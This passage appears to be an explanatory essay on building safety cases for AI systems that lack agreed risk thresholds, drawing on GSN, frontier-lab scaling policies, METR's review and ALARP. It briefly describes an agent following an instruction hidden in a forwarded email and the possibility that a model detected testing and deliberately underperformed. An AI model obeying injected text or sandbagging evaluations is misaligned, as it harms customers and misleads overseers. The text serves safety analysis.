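# How to write a safety case for AI systems that lack a clear performance threshold

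## What a safety case is and what it expects of a threshold

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that makes or runs the system normally writes it. A reviewer, preferably an independent one, looks for flaws in the argument, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system may go into service. The burden of proof is on the author, so readers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the argument has to be about outcomes. The author therefore has to explain why the test results, or the procedures the engineers followed, mean that the risk is acceptably low.

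The acceptance criterion defines what counts as "acceptably low" risk. It often takes the form of a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and size of harm. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below 1 in 10 million a year. A general-purpose AI system may have no agreed limit, or only one that no test can check. The author then has to work out what can honestly be argued without a usable limit.

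Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites and, with them, a requirement for safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces how other British industries followed: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways in 1994, when privatisation was breaking up the network, and defence procurement in 1996. Civil aviation adopted safety cases for services on the ground, but regulators still certify aircraft without them, and aircraft have an excellent safety record, which is a reason not to assume that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether they make anything safer. Industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving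 it in people's heads.

By 2024 the idea of a safety case had reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each put something like a safety case into their plans for more dangerous future models. That year AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out to sketch safety cases with outside researchers, but warned that nobody could yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of the time. Buhl and colleagues described what a developer's safety case might contain in the same year.

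### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the train stops within 800 metres". Evidence is anything that gives a reader grounds to believe the claim, such as a test result, an inspection report or a calculation. The argument connects the two. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, treats this structure as a way of thinking more than a format. A safety case is incomplete if any claim lacks evidence, and evidence doesn't support the case until someone ties it to a claim.

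Two conventions for writing safety cases date from the 1990s, and they use the word "argument" differently. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, an argument is a single link, the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, the argument is the whole hierarchy of claims, from the broad one at the top to the narrow ones that rest directly on evidence. Both conventions draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal reasoning.

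GSN is a way of drawing the hierarchy. A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's term for a claim. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. The author can place a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, between a goal and the smaller goals beneath it to explain how the smaller goals together support the larger one. Context (definitions and facts that a reader needs), justifications for the chosen approach, and assumptions (statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported) go to the side. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which maintains the notation, cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

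The diagrams are optional. *Safety Case Notations*, a NASA working paper by Holloway, presents one GSN argument in five kinds of text, including an indented outline. The outline below is an invented case for a domestic water heater. A thermostat switches the heater off when the water is hot. If the thermostat sticks, a separate cut-out should break the circuit before the tank overheats.

- Goal 1: The heater is safe enough for use in a private home.
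  - Context: The product standard requires that users cannot touch a live part, and that fewer than 1 heater in 10,000 overheats in a year.
  - Strategy: Deal with each hazard on the list in turn.
  - Assumption: The list contains every credible hazard.
  - Goal 1.1: Users cannot touch a live part.
    - Solution: Inspection report on the casing.
  - Goal 1.2: Fewer than 1 heater in 10,000 overheats in a year.
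    - Strategy: Multiply the yearly chance that the thermostat sticks by the chance that the cut-out then fails.
    - Goal 1.2.1: Fewer than 1 thermostat in 10 sticks in a year.
      - Solution: Repair records for the same thermostat in earlier models.
    - Goal 1.2.2: When the thermostat has stuck, the cut-out fails less than 1 time in 1,000.
      - Solution: 3,000 trials with a disabled thermostat, in which the cut-out worked every time.

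The arithmetic is 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000. If the cut-out failed 1 time in 1,000 or more, 3,000 successful trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so the run supports Goal 1.2.2 with 95% confidence.

Holloway's example has the same structure and concerns a control system with three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, shows that one of them cannot occur. The other two, one catastrophic and one major, have limits of one in a million a year and one in a thousand a year. The evidence for these is fault tree analysis, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts fail. Holloway still avoids the word "prove", because safety arguments are inductive and their conclusions hold only to some level of confidence.

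### What the water heater case depends on

The heater case depends on an agreed pass mark, a complete list of hazards, and tests that represent real use.

The pass mark came from outside. The manufacturer did not choose 1 in 10,000; it was in the product standard, just as the limits in Holloway's example come from a separate document of tolerable risks. Take the number away and the engineers could still report how often the heater overheats, but they could not say whether that was good enough. (In Britain a number may not end the matter, because operators also have a duty to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".)

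If the wall bracket can give way and drop a full tank on somebody, Goal 1 is false even though Goals 1.1 and 1.2 are both still true. The argument depends on the assumption that the list contains every credible hazard. An assumption is by definition a statement the author leaves unsupported, and SCSC uses almost exactly this one as an example. For a water heater, the risk of missing a hazard is tolerable because the device has few parts, engineers can check how each could break, and decades of accident reports show what they have missed. ONR expects nuclear operators to do the same thing thoroughly and systematically.

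The laboratory could easily test the wrong heaters. Thermostats stick mostly in old heaters in hard-water districts, where limescale builds up and might also jam the cut-out. If the laboratory ran its 3,000 trials on new heaters filled with soft water, the results would not support Goal 1.2.2, which is about cut-outs in heaters whose thermostats have already stuck. ONR tells inspectors to ask whether each piece of evidence matches the real-world situation. If it doesn't, and no better evidence can be found, SCSC advises weakening the claim until the evidence covers it, then working back up to check whether the claims that depend on it also need rewording. With only that evidence, the manufacturer would have to narrow Goal 1.2.2, and then Goal 1, to new heaters in soft-water districts, which would leave it with a smaller market.

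### An AI agent with access to customer accounts

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle its customer-account work. The agent is a language model connected to the company's software, so it can look up an account, change an address, issue a refund or reset a password without an employee. It will handle 10 million tasks a year. Before launch, engineers test it on 3,000 realistic tasks, and it has no serious failures, such as paying the wrong person or giving a stranger someone's account details.

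Three thousand clean trials were enough for the heater's cut-out but are not enough for the agent. The most obvious reason is that no product standard sets how many misdirected payments in 10 million tasks are tolerable, so the engineers have no pass mark to compare their result with. This is pressing because of the volume of work. A clean run of 3,000 is compatible with a failure rate of just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean nearly 10,000 serious failures over a year. A rate of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable for the cut-out because it mattered only after the thermostat had stuck, whereas the agent acts on every task.

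The hazard list is a bigger problem. The company can list the balances, addresses and passwords the agent can access, but not every way the agent might mishandle them. For example, a customer forwards an email in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction to change the bank details, and the agent follows it. Two messages describe the same broken kettle in different words, and the agent refunds it twice. A woman writes that her father has died, and the agent closes an account that her mother still uses. Engineers can add these cases to the list and test for them, but they cannot complete the list, because the agent accepts any text and can combine its permitted actions in any order. These are open-ended failure modes, which nobody can list in full before the system goes into use.

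Buhl and colleagues think it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario one by one for a system that many people use in open-ended ways. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, trace the problem to how AI systems are developed. Engineers build a water heater to a specification and can ask what happens if each part departs from it, whereas developers train a language model and find out afterwards what it can do. Engineers can't prove that their list of a heater's possible failures is complete either, and Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already cope with a good deal of uncertainty, including human operators and gradual change. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because new ways for a heater to fail are rare, while an agent may meet kinds of request every week that nobody had in mind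 when writing the tests.

The agent comes closest to the heater in its tests, since its 3,000 tasks are realistic, but the tests still leave gaps. A fraudster will try one wording after another until something works, while the heater's cut-out faces hazards such as limescale, which don't adapt to get past it. The system may also change. Many companies build agents on another firm's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the other firm can update it without notice. The 3,000 results would then describe a system that the company no longer runs.

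### Missing, vague and untestable thresholds

People who say that an AI system "has no threshold" can mean quite different things, and each meaning calls for different work.

The company has no threshold because nobody has agreed on one yet. Another million test tasks would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but they would not settle whether that rate is acceptable. Someone with the authority to set a standard has to choose one, perhaps by comparing the agent with the staff who do the work now.

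A threshold is vague when people have agreed on it but cannot measure anything against it. For example, a board might resolve that the agent must pose "no unacceptable risk to customers". Two reviewers then read the record of a refund that went to a customer's former husband, whose name was still on the account. One calls it a serious failure, the other does not, and the resolution gives them no way to decide. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for frontier AI to start from broad wording like this. Broad wording is acceptable at the start. The heater case opened with "safe enough", and SCSC lets an author leave "safe" undefined in the top goal because the goals underneath will define it. Wording that is just as loose becomes a problem at the bottom of the case, where a claim has to meet a test result.

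An untestable threshold is clear but too strict to check before launch. Suppose the board makes its vague threshold precise by defining a serious failure and allowing one a year, or 1 in 10 million tasks. By the reasoning that made 3,000 trials enough for a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the engineers would now need about 30 million test tasks without a serious failure, which is three years of the agent's entire workload.

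Engineers in other fields do work with limits this strict, and they didn't have to watch Holloway's control system for a million years or 10,000 heaters for a year. In both cases they calculated a small failure rate from larger ones that they could get from tests or repair records. So whether a threshold can be tested depends on both the number and how far engineers can divide the system into parts they can assess separately. They can't divide a language model very far. Lee and colleagues note that safety arguments built on understanding each component do not fully carry over to large neural networks. The company could still put a separate check around the model, such as an employee who approves every change of bank details, and multiply the two failure rates as the heater's engineers did. But the result would be correct only if it used the employee's failure rate on requests that had already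 fooled the model, and a forged letter good enough to deceive the model may well deceive the employee too.

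## Why thresholds are hard to set for general-purpose AI

When a limit on harm is too strict to test, engineers can instead set a limit on something easier to measure. Frontier AI companies have mostly done this, using capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer treats a model as able to cause or enable severe harm. If a model reaches it, the developer strengthens the safeguards or doesn't release the model.

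*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain considers a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The capability thresholds that AI companies publish look quite different. One of Anthropic's applies to any model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, without specifying a probability or a number of deaths.

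The European Union's AI Act uses an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues would use training computation only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

### How a capability threshold should follow from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's capability to the harm that might result, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators already do roughly this when they use risk limits to decide which safety measures a plant needs.

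The company can derive a simple threshold for the customer-account agent from the losses it will accept. Suppose the board will accept fraud losses of £1 million a year through the agent. The company's records show 20,000 attempted frauds a year, and a successful one costs £500 on average. If every attempt worked, the company would lose £10 million, so at most 1 attempt in 10 may succeed. Testers can check that rate with a few hundred staged frauds, but they could not test the annual loss directly. The weak point is the figure of 20,000, because fraudsters tell each other what works, and the attempts would multiply if the agent proved easier to fool than the staff.

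Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the better kind in principle because they are set in terms of what people actually care about. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. But they advised against letting risk estimates determine decisions on their own. Estimates of AI risk were highly unreliable, and a strict rule based on them would reward companies for producing low estimates. Deciding how much benefit justifies how much harm, when the same ability can lead to both, also requires a value judgment that a risk estimate cannot provide. In 2024, they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates would be one consideration among several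 at both stages, with a larger role if they improved.

### Where the derivation breaks down

Few published thresholds were set this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that the companies had produced them ad hoc, with little justification. The wording is often vague. In September 2025 Google DeepMind set its threshold for cyberattacks at "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Meaningful" leaves assessors as much room to disagree as "unacceptable risk" did in the board's resolution about the customer-account agent.

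Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which applied to any model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Anterola and colleagues report that the company conceded in April 2026 that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic said the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and in May it rewrote the threshold. The current version, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. An evaluator can at least begin to design a study around that, but the new threshold is also narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that it covers only one route to such a weapon, the replacement of scarce experts.

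Even a clearly worded threshold has to be tested by proxy. Testers can't let someone attempt a mass killing to find out whether a model enables it, so they use tasks that stand in for parts of the real thing, such as questions about laboratory protocols or an attack on a simulated network. These tasks can miss the parts that matter. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that most tests cover planning and laboratory troubleshooting. There are no agreed tests of what AI adds to stabilising and spreading a biological agent, the steps with the worst potential consequences.

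Proxy tests also become less useful as models improve. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models do badly on it. Once they get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and scores no longer show how far any model is from the threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests it runs, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

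Thresholds are also hard to set because data on some harms is missing. The company with the agent could look up how many frauds people attempt and what each one costs. Nobody can do that for sophisticated biological attacks, because practically none have succeeded in modern times, or for AI systems that take over AI research, because that has no precedent.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a certain set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. Inside the company, the commitments were meant to make safeguards a condition of launching a model. Anthropic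 also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments could agree to act.

The commitments became less specific well before the 2026 rewrite. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and it gave up a fixed safety buffer for similar reasons. It also demoted its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, because it had come to think the original level did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards.

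Some of the original plan worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with weapons, as a precaution, without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic gave several reasons for completely rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. If it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could hardly use the crossing to persuade others. Governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Anthropic also said a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards envisioned for the higher levels, and cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft that described the strictest security standard as "currently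 not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet their requirements, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Capability thresholds remain, but in the industry-wide part each one now requires a "strong argument" that the harm will not follow, which is close to a safety case, instead of the list of controls in earlier versions. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. However, if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make the strong argument, and if all its competitors have good precautions, it promises to match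 them. It publishes a risk report with its overall assessment every three to six months and publicly grades itself against a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Mowshowitz complains that thresholds fail at their purpose if companies relax them under pressure. He now expects Anthropic to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He doesn't want rules that can never become more lenient, because then nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release something are good at finding reasons to make an exception. Koessler and colleagues shared this worry, and listed preventing motivated reasoning among the benefits of setting limits in advance. Mowshowitz also grants that Anthropic's release decisions have seemed good so far, and that its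 risk reports contain alarming things it did not have to disclose.

The replication threshold supports Anthropic's position, since honouring it would have required safeguards that the company no longer thought the danger justified. Cyberattacks are a better example for the critics. Until 2026 the policy listed them as a possible serious risk with an unclear threshold, and version 3.0 left them out. Anterola and colleagues compare how two models released in April 2026 performed on the same simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed it as "High" under its own threshold, added safeguards and limited access to the riskier uses. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the company to take precautions,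 though it was free to do so.

### Judging a threshold after the tests saturate

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had reached this threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

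That verdict depended little on the tests. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks. For another set, Anthropic had decided that a score of up to 0.6 would show that a model was not as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so widely that some of them must have been guessing or measuring different things.

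In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a review of this judgement. Its most damaging point is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at nearly zero, even though a 40% risk is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

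Five of the 16 survey participants had not ticked that box at first. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic went back to only those five to ask what they had meant. Anthropic explained that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold and that others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since its title named the safety level at stake and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because software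 developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI was affecting their work.

The argument also had a gap that no survey could fill. The dangers Anthropic describes come from the speed of research, which might increase dramatically without full automation. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

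METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but did not remove anything.) The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so a safety case for that decision could not have used it.

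Anthropic kept revising its threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress. Version 3.0 described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and readers pointed out that this might mean faster progress or merely more productive researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant faster progress. Under the July version, 3.4, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

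Version 3.4 took effect a week before the cut-off date of the next risk report, which came out in August, so Mowshowitz's suspicion of well-timed changes is understandable. But the change probably did not decide the outcome. According to Webull, which carried a news report on the document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. On that estimate the case that Anthropic had excluded in July had not come about. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, one step up from February, and judged that its models still did not meet the threshold. It was "less confident in this assessment" than before, in words that Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quoted, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. (The same report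 raised the risk from misaligned models to low as well.)

### The case that thresholds can be derived

Anterola and colleagues think that much of this disorder is avoidable. They want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check, with each company free to be stricter, so that no company gains by choosing a weaker line than its competitors. For deliberate misuse they start from expected harm and use the same multiplication as in the fraud example:

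expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how people access the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service. It is lower if the company vets its users, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, since people can then remove its safeguards.

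The cybercrime analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year (range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). On that basis, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if it were open to the public. The analysis compares this with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's AI safety law treats an incident as catastrophic. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the company's controls would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow.

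These figures are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the split of the $500 billion between types of attack, the effect of AI on each type and the access factors themselves. The $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is the sum of a year's attacks, most of them small. The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders, although nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. They are therefore confident in only one result, that the added harm from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion. Uncertainty in the starting figure does little to weaken that result, because even with a baseline of $100 billion the added harm would be about $14 billion.

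The team's proposed threshold for cyberattacks is based on what models can do, and the team says it would keep the threshold even if the dollar figures changed. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand and give the model a set budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. This threshold is clear and checkable, and no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first to do so marked a real change. However, one lucky run could still cross the threshold. The rule uses the lower confidence bound on the success rate to prevent this, but with the chosen formula, that bound is above zero after even a single success.

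In biology, the method produced no threshold. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining the materials, enhancing the agent, stabilising it, spreading it and evading detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the planning right and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all the later stages. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, while one that helped in the laboratory could raise it far more. How much AI helps at the practical stages therefore matters most, but nobody has published an estimate of this that several companies accept.

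The closest substitute is Anthropic's trials, in which people draft plans with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were so small that the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately performed worse. Breach reports can be used to correct a wrong cyber estimate, but for biology Anterola and colleagues could only describe the threshold they would set if someone gathered the missing estimates.

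One proposed threshold for automated AI research is AI progress running at five times its usual rate for three months. It was chosen to fit what all three companies have already published, not calculated from the harm such research could cause. Three months at that rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the usual rate, gives the same gain over a full year, so the proposed threshold is harder to cross, and all three companies could accept it without tightening their own. However, nobody could confirm that it had been crossed until three months of extremely fast progress had already happened.

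At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies took adequate measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed such thresholds for risks ranging from weapons to discrimination, and advised companies to aim for "good, not perfect" ones while data was scarce. All of these proposals still require someone to decide how much harm is too much. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the best claim to decide this, and in November 2026 the House of Commons business committee called for a definition of acceptable risk from AI.

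## Choosing a standard of "safe enough" without an agreed number

According to *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022), a guide from the engineering consultancy Hatch, it is generally agreed that a political process should set the limits on railway risk and that these limits should reflect society's values. No such process has produced a number for the customer-account agent, but the company can borrow a rule from industries that have had to settle the same question. Most of these rules replace "how much risk is acceptable?" with something the company can look up or measure, such as how often the present staff make mistakes.

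| Acceptance criterion | What it requires | What the author needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds very little to the risk of death people already face | Death rates, and an estimate of the deaths the system would cause | The harm is something other than death, or the limit is too strict to test |
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") | The system is at least as safe as comparable existing systems | A comparable system with a known record | No machine has done the job before |
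| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm than the people who do the job now | A measured human error rate | The human record is poor or unknown |
| Marginal risk | The risk added to a baseline stays within a limit | A baseline and a limit on the increase | The harm is new, or the baseline keeps moving |
| ALARP | Risk falls until further reduction would cost out of proportion to its benefit | The cost and effect of further safety measures | The best affordable system is still dangerous |

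MEM limits the risk to each individual, as Global Railway Review explains. Suppose 2 in 10,000 people in the healthiest age group die each year, and a single technical system may add no more than 5% to that rate. The system may then kill at most 1 in 100,000 of the people exposed to it each year. Limits this low are hard for AI to meet, and they are of little use to the company, because a misdirected refund causes financial loss and distress but hardly ever a death.

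GAMAB is prominent in European transport regulation, where a new signalling system usually replaces an older one with a known record. AI often takes over work that only people have done, and positive risk balance handles this case by comparing the system with people. For automated vehicles, it includes expecting them to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This target is generally easier to meet than MEM's, because human drivers crash fairly often.

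Marginal risk is the new system's risk minus the baseline's, so it can be negative. An author who uses it has to state the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### A human baseline for the agent

Suppose the company audits its staff's work and finds 20 serious errors per million tasks, or 200 a year at 10 million tasks a year. If the board adopts positive risk balance, the agent may make no more than 200 serious errors a year, or 1 in 50,000 tasks. This limit is 200 times looser than the one error a year that the board considered earlier, but supporting it at 95% confidence would still take about 150,000 test tasks without a serious error.

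The comparison is fair only if the auditors count the same things for the staff and the agent. They need one definition of a serious error, which must settle cases like the refund sent to a customer's former husband. The mix of tasks has to match too. If staff pass difficult requests to a supervisor and the agent has nobody to pass them to, the human figure should cover the staff and the supervisor together, on all the requests the agent will receive.

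### Why ALARP needs a limit beside it

ALARP does not depend on a baseline. It comes from British law, where the court in the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), held that an employer must remove a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The word "grossly" means that a company may have to pay for a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, although nobody has agreed on how much more. The standard also becomes stricter as technology improves, because a check that is impractical now may be cheap next year. This is useful for AI, where any fixed list of precautions soon goes out of date.

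However, a developer can do everything reasonably practicable and still have a dangerous product. Suppose the best available software for recognising traffic signs misses 1 stop sign in 200, and no reasonable amount of further work would improve it. The software satisfies ALARP, but a car that relied on it and passed ten stop signs a day would miss one about every three weeks, often when somebody else had right of way. British safety regulators therefore treat some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and an author cannot use ALARP to work out where that upper limit lies.

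### Two claims in one case

A safety case can cover this gap by dividing its top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe, into two claims with separate arguments:

- **Target claim:** the failure rate is below a fixed limit, derived from a baseline, at a stated level of confidence.
- **ALARP claim:** the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

A forklift driver who meets a pedestrian in a factory looks for eye contact or a wave that means "go ahead". An automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries materials around the factory, needs an AI component that recognises these signals if it is to work as flexibly as the forklift. The dangerous failure is detecting a signal that nobody gave, and the target claim is that this happens in no more than 1 in N cases. The developers set N by working out how rare the failure must be for the vehicle to be at least as safe as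 a human driver. They also choose how sure they need to be, for instance by requiring that a component that misses the target has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test.

Only the final test can support the target claim. Its data has to represent the factory where the vehicle will work, and the developers must not have used any of it to build or tune the component. Their earlier checks can't support this claim, because they kept adjusting the component to do well on them. But those checks, along with the choices of training data and design, are much of the evidence for the ALARP claim.

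Both claims depend on the specification of where the vehicle will operate and what it must do, and on what happens after launch. If the factory adds a night shift in poor light, the test results may no longer apply. Operators need a way to notice this, and the failures they record can help developers improve the next version.

The ALARP claim is difficult to support because, for many AI safety measures, nobody knows how much is enough. For example, engineers can record what share of a neural network's units their tests activate, but no evidence shows what share would be sufficient for a vehicle in a factory. The developers can instead track how much each round of work improves the component and stop when another round would cost too much for the improvement it brings. When searching for better training settings, for example, they continue as long as the results keep improving by a worthwhile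 amount.

A critic can object that the developers may have tried the wrong measures, because so little is known about which ones work and in which combinations. Improvement could level off only because they had exhausted one approach. This is a fair objection to any ALARP claim about AI at present, and a good reason to record the alternatives the team considered and rejected.

### Where ALARP stops for the agent

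Suppose a larger trial suggests that the agent would make 150 serious errors a year, and the company is considering two further measures. It could phone customers on their old number before changing their bank details, or have an employee review every refund.

| Measure | Cost per year | Serious errors avoided per year | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call before a change of bank details | £180,000 | 60 | £3,000 |
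| Employee review of every refund, added after the phone call | £900,000 | 30 | £30,000 |

The company puts the harm from a serious error at £2,000, including lost money, staff time and the customer's distress. The board decides that a cost is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit, so the company will pay up to £6,000 to avoid an error. The phone call costs one and a half times its benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the call, but ALARP requires it, and making it reduces the agent's errors to 90 a year. The refund review costs 15 times its benefit, so ALARP does not require it.

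The order of the calculation matters because the two measures prevent some of the same errors. The refund review would avoid 45 errors by itself, but the phone call already prevents 15 of those, so the review prevents only 30 more. Using 45 would give a cost of £20,000 per error, which is too low.

Under the target claim alone, the company could have launched with 150 errors a year and skipped the phone call. If the trial instead suggests 280 errors, the phone call would reduce them to 220, which would satisfy ALARP but not the target. The company would also have to either pay for the refund review, which would bring the figure to 190, or give the agent less to do. Even 190 might not be enough, because the tests have to show with 95% confidence that the true figure is below 200, and an agent that close to the limit would usually fail them.

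### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

An auditor can usually find out whether a refund went to the right person. In some kinds of work there is no ground truth, meaning no correct answer against which to mark a decision. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, give four reasons for this:

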